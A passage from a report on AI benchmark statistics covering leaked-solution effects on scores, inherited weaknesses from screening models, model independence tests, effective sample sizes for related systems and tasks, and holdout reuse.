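|---|---|
| Claude | +0.7 |
| GPT | +2.9 |
| GLM | −1.6 |
| Gemini | −5.8 |
| Average | −1.0 (95% interval −6.9 to +5.0) |

The average change is close to zero, but the interval is too wide to rule out a large effect from leaked solutions. A change of −6.9, the lower end of the interval, could mean that leaks had added 6.9 points on 38 of the 84 tasks, or about three points overall. Newer Claude, GPT and GLM models scored about six points higher than their predecessors, so leaks could account for about half of that gain. Narrowing the interval to two points either side of the average would take about 16 families with the same spread between them, and the benchmark has four.

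The test could also miss some effects of exposure. The October tasks' descriptions and checks had been public for longer, so exposure to those could offset any effect of exposure to the April solutions. Turkel and colleagues note that the test can't detect exposure that older and newer models share. They ran the models between May and July 2026, less than four months after publishing the April solutions, which left little time for any model to train on them.

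Using a system to screen test items can lower the scores of its successors. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, built a grammar test in 30 languages from sentences that fooled at least two of five models, one of which was Grok 4.1 Fast. To measure the effect, they rescored every model on only the sentences that qualified without counting a given company's model. Leaving Grok out of the screening raised the scores of models from its maker, xAI, by 0.07 relative to the others, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a large shift, since the best model scores 0.36.

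The effect persisted for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, which had no part in choosing the sentences. Google and OpenAI also had a model among the five, but their families' scores barely moved (+0.02 and −0.01). Later models may therefore inherit weaknesses from earlier ones, but they do not always do so. Exposure raises scores and inherited weaknesses lower them, so a later model with an unchanged score may have been affected by both.

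Company names don't reliably show whether one model was derived from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests that compare two models' parameters to determine whether their developers trained them independently. The tests showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. Outsiders can't run such tests on models whose parameters are secret, so they depend on what developers disclose.

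### Related systems count for less

Systems that share a model or a developer overlap much as correlated setups do, so the formula for setups applies with one change. For *n* systems in families of *m*, with a correlation of *r* within each family, the effective number is:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

For 28 systems in seven families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the effective number of systems is 28/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 11. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats using such a number in other formulas as a first approximation. On that basis, the interval for AuditRepairBench's pooled correlation would widen from 0.39–0.86 to about 0.09–0.92.

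The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and models in real families can be more alike than that. Turkel and colleagues estimated that 79% of the variation in ability among their 13 models lay between the four families, compared with about 25% for random groupings of the same models. If we take 0.79 as a rough value for *r*, the 13 models carry about as much information on ability as four or five unrelated ones. Other results, such as how far a system moves in a ranking, could vary either more or less within families than ability does.

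How researchers define a family also matters. When Hu and colleagues resampled whole families, they grouped agents by method, such as debating or planning first. Two agents with the same language model could therefore be in different families, and the resampling would treat them as unrelated.

Tasks can also be related. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule. A model that gets one right usually gets the others right too, with a correlation of about 0.9. The questions therefore carry only as much information as about 130 independent ones, a fortieth of their number, and the benchmark can't separate its top three models. But in OpenGameEval, results on tasks set in the same game world had a correlation of about zero. Researchers need to measure this correlation, because tasks with a shared origin don't always produce similar results.

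### How a holdout gets used up

Later systems are a fair test of a benchmark only while their results don't influence it. Suppose researchers check a scoring rule on 12 later systems, dislike the result, adjust the rule and check again, then report the best of 20 attempts. Even if the 20 rules were unrelated to one another and to the outcome, the best rule's correlation with the outcome would typically be about 0.55. The chance that at least one rule reached 0.60, the minimum that Hu and colleagues set for their pooled result, would be roughly one in three.

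This is the winner's curse again, and it occurs even if researchers only choose between rules and never refit them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that repeated choices of this kind can fit a rule to the holdout, and gives a method for limiting this overfitting. The method compares each result on the original data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, researchers see only the result on the original data, so they learn almost nothing about the holdout that could influence their next choice.

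According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size. It can therefore handle many when the holdout has thousands of independent entries, but far fewer when it has a dozen related agents.

Once researchers refit the rule on later systems, those systems can no longer test it, because they are part of the pool that built it. In the two-by-two design, using one cell can also compromise another. If researchers adjust a rule after seeing how later systems fare under their own evaluators, those systems no longer provide an independent test when a community evaluator scores them. To keep the test of later systems under community evaluators independent, researchers need to set aside some of each, settle the analysis in advance, and look at the results only once.
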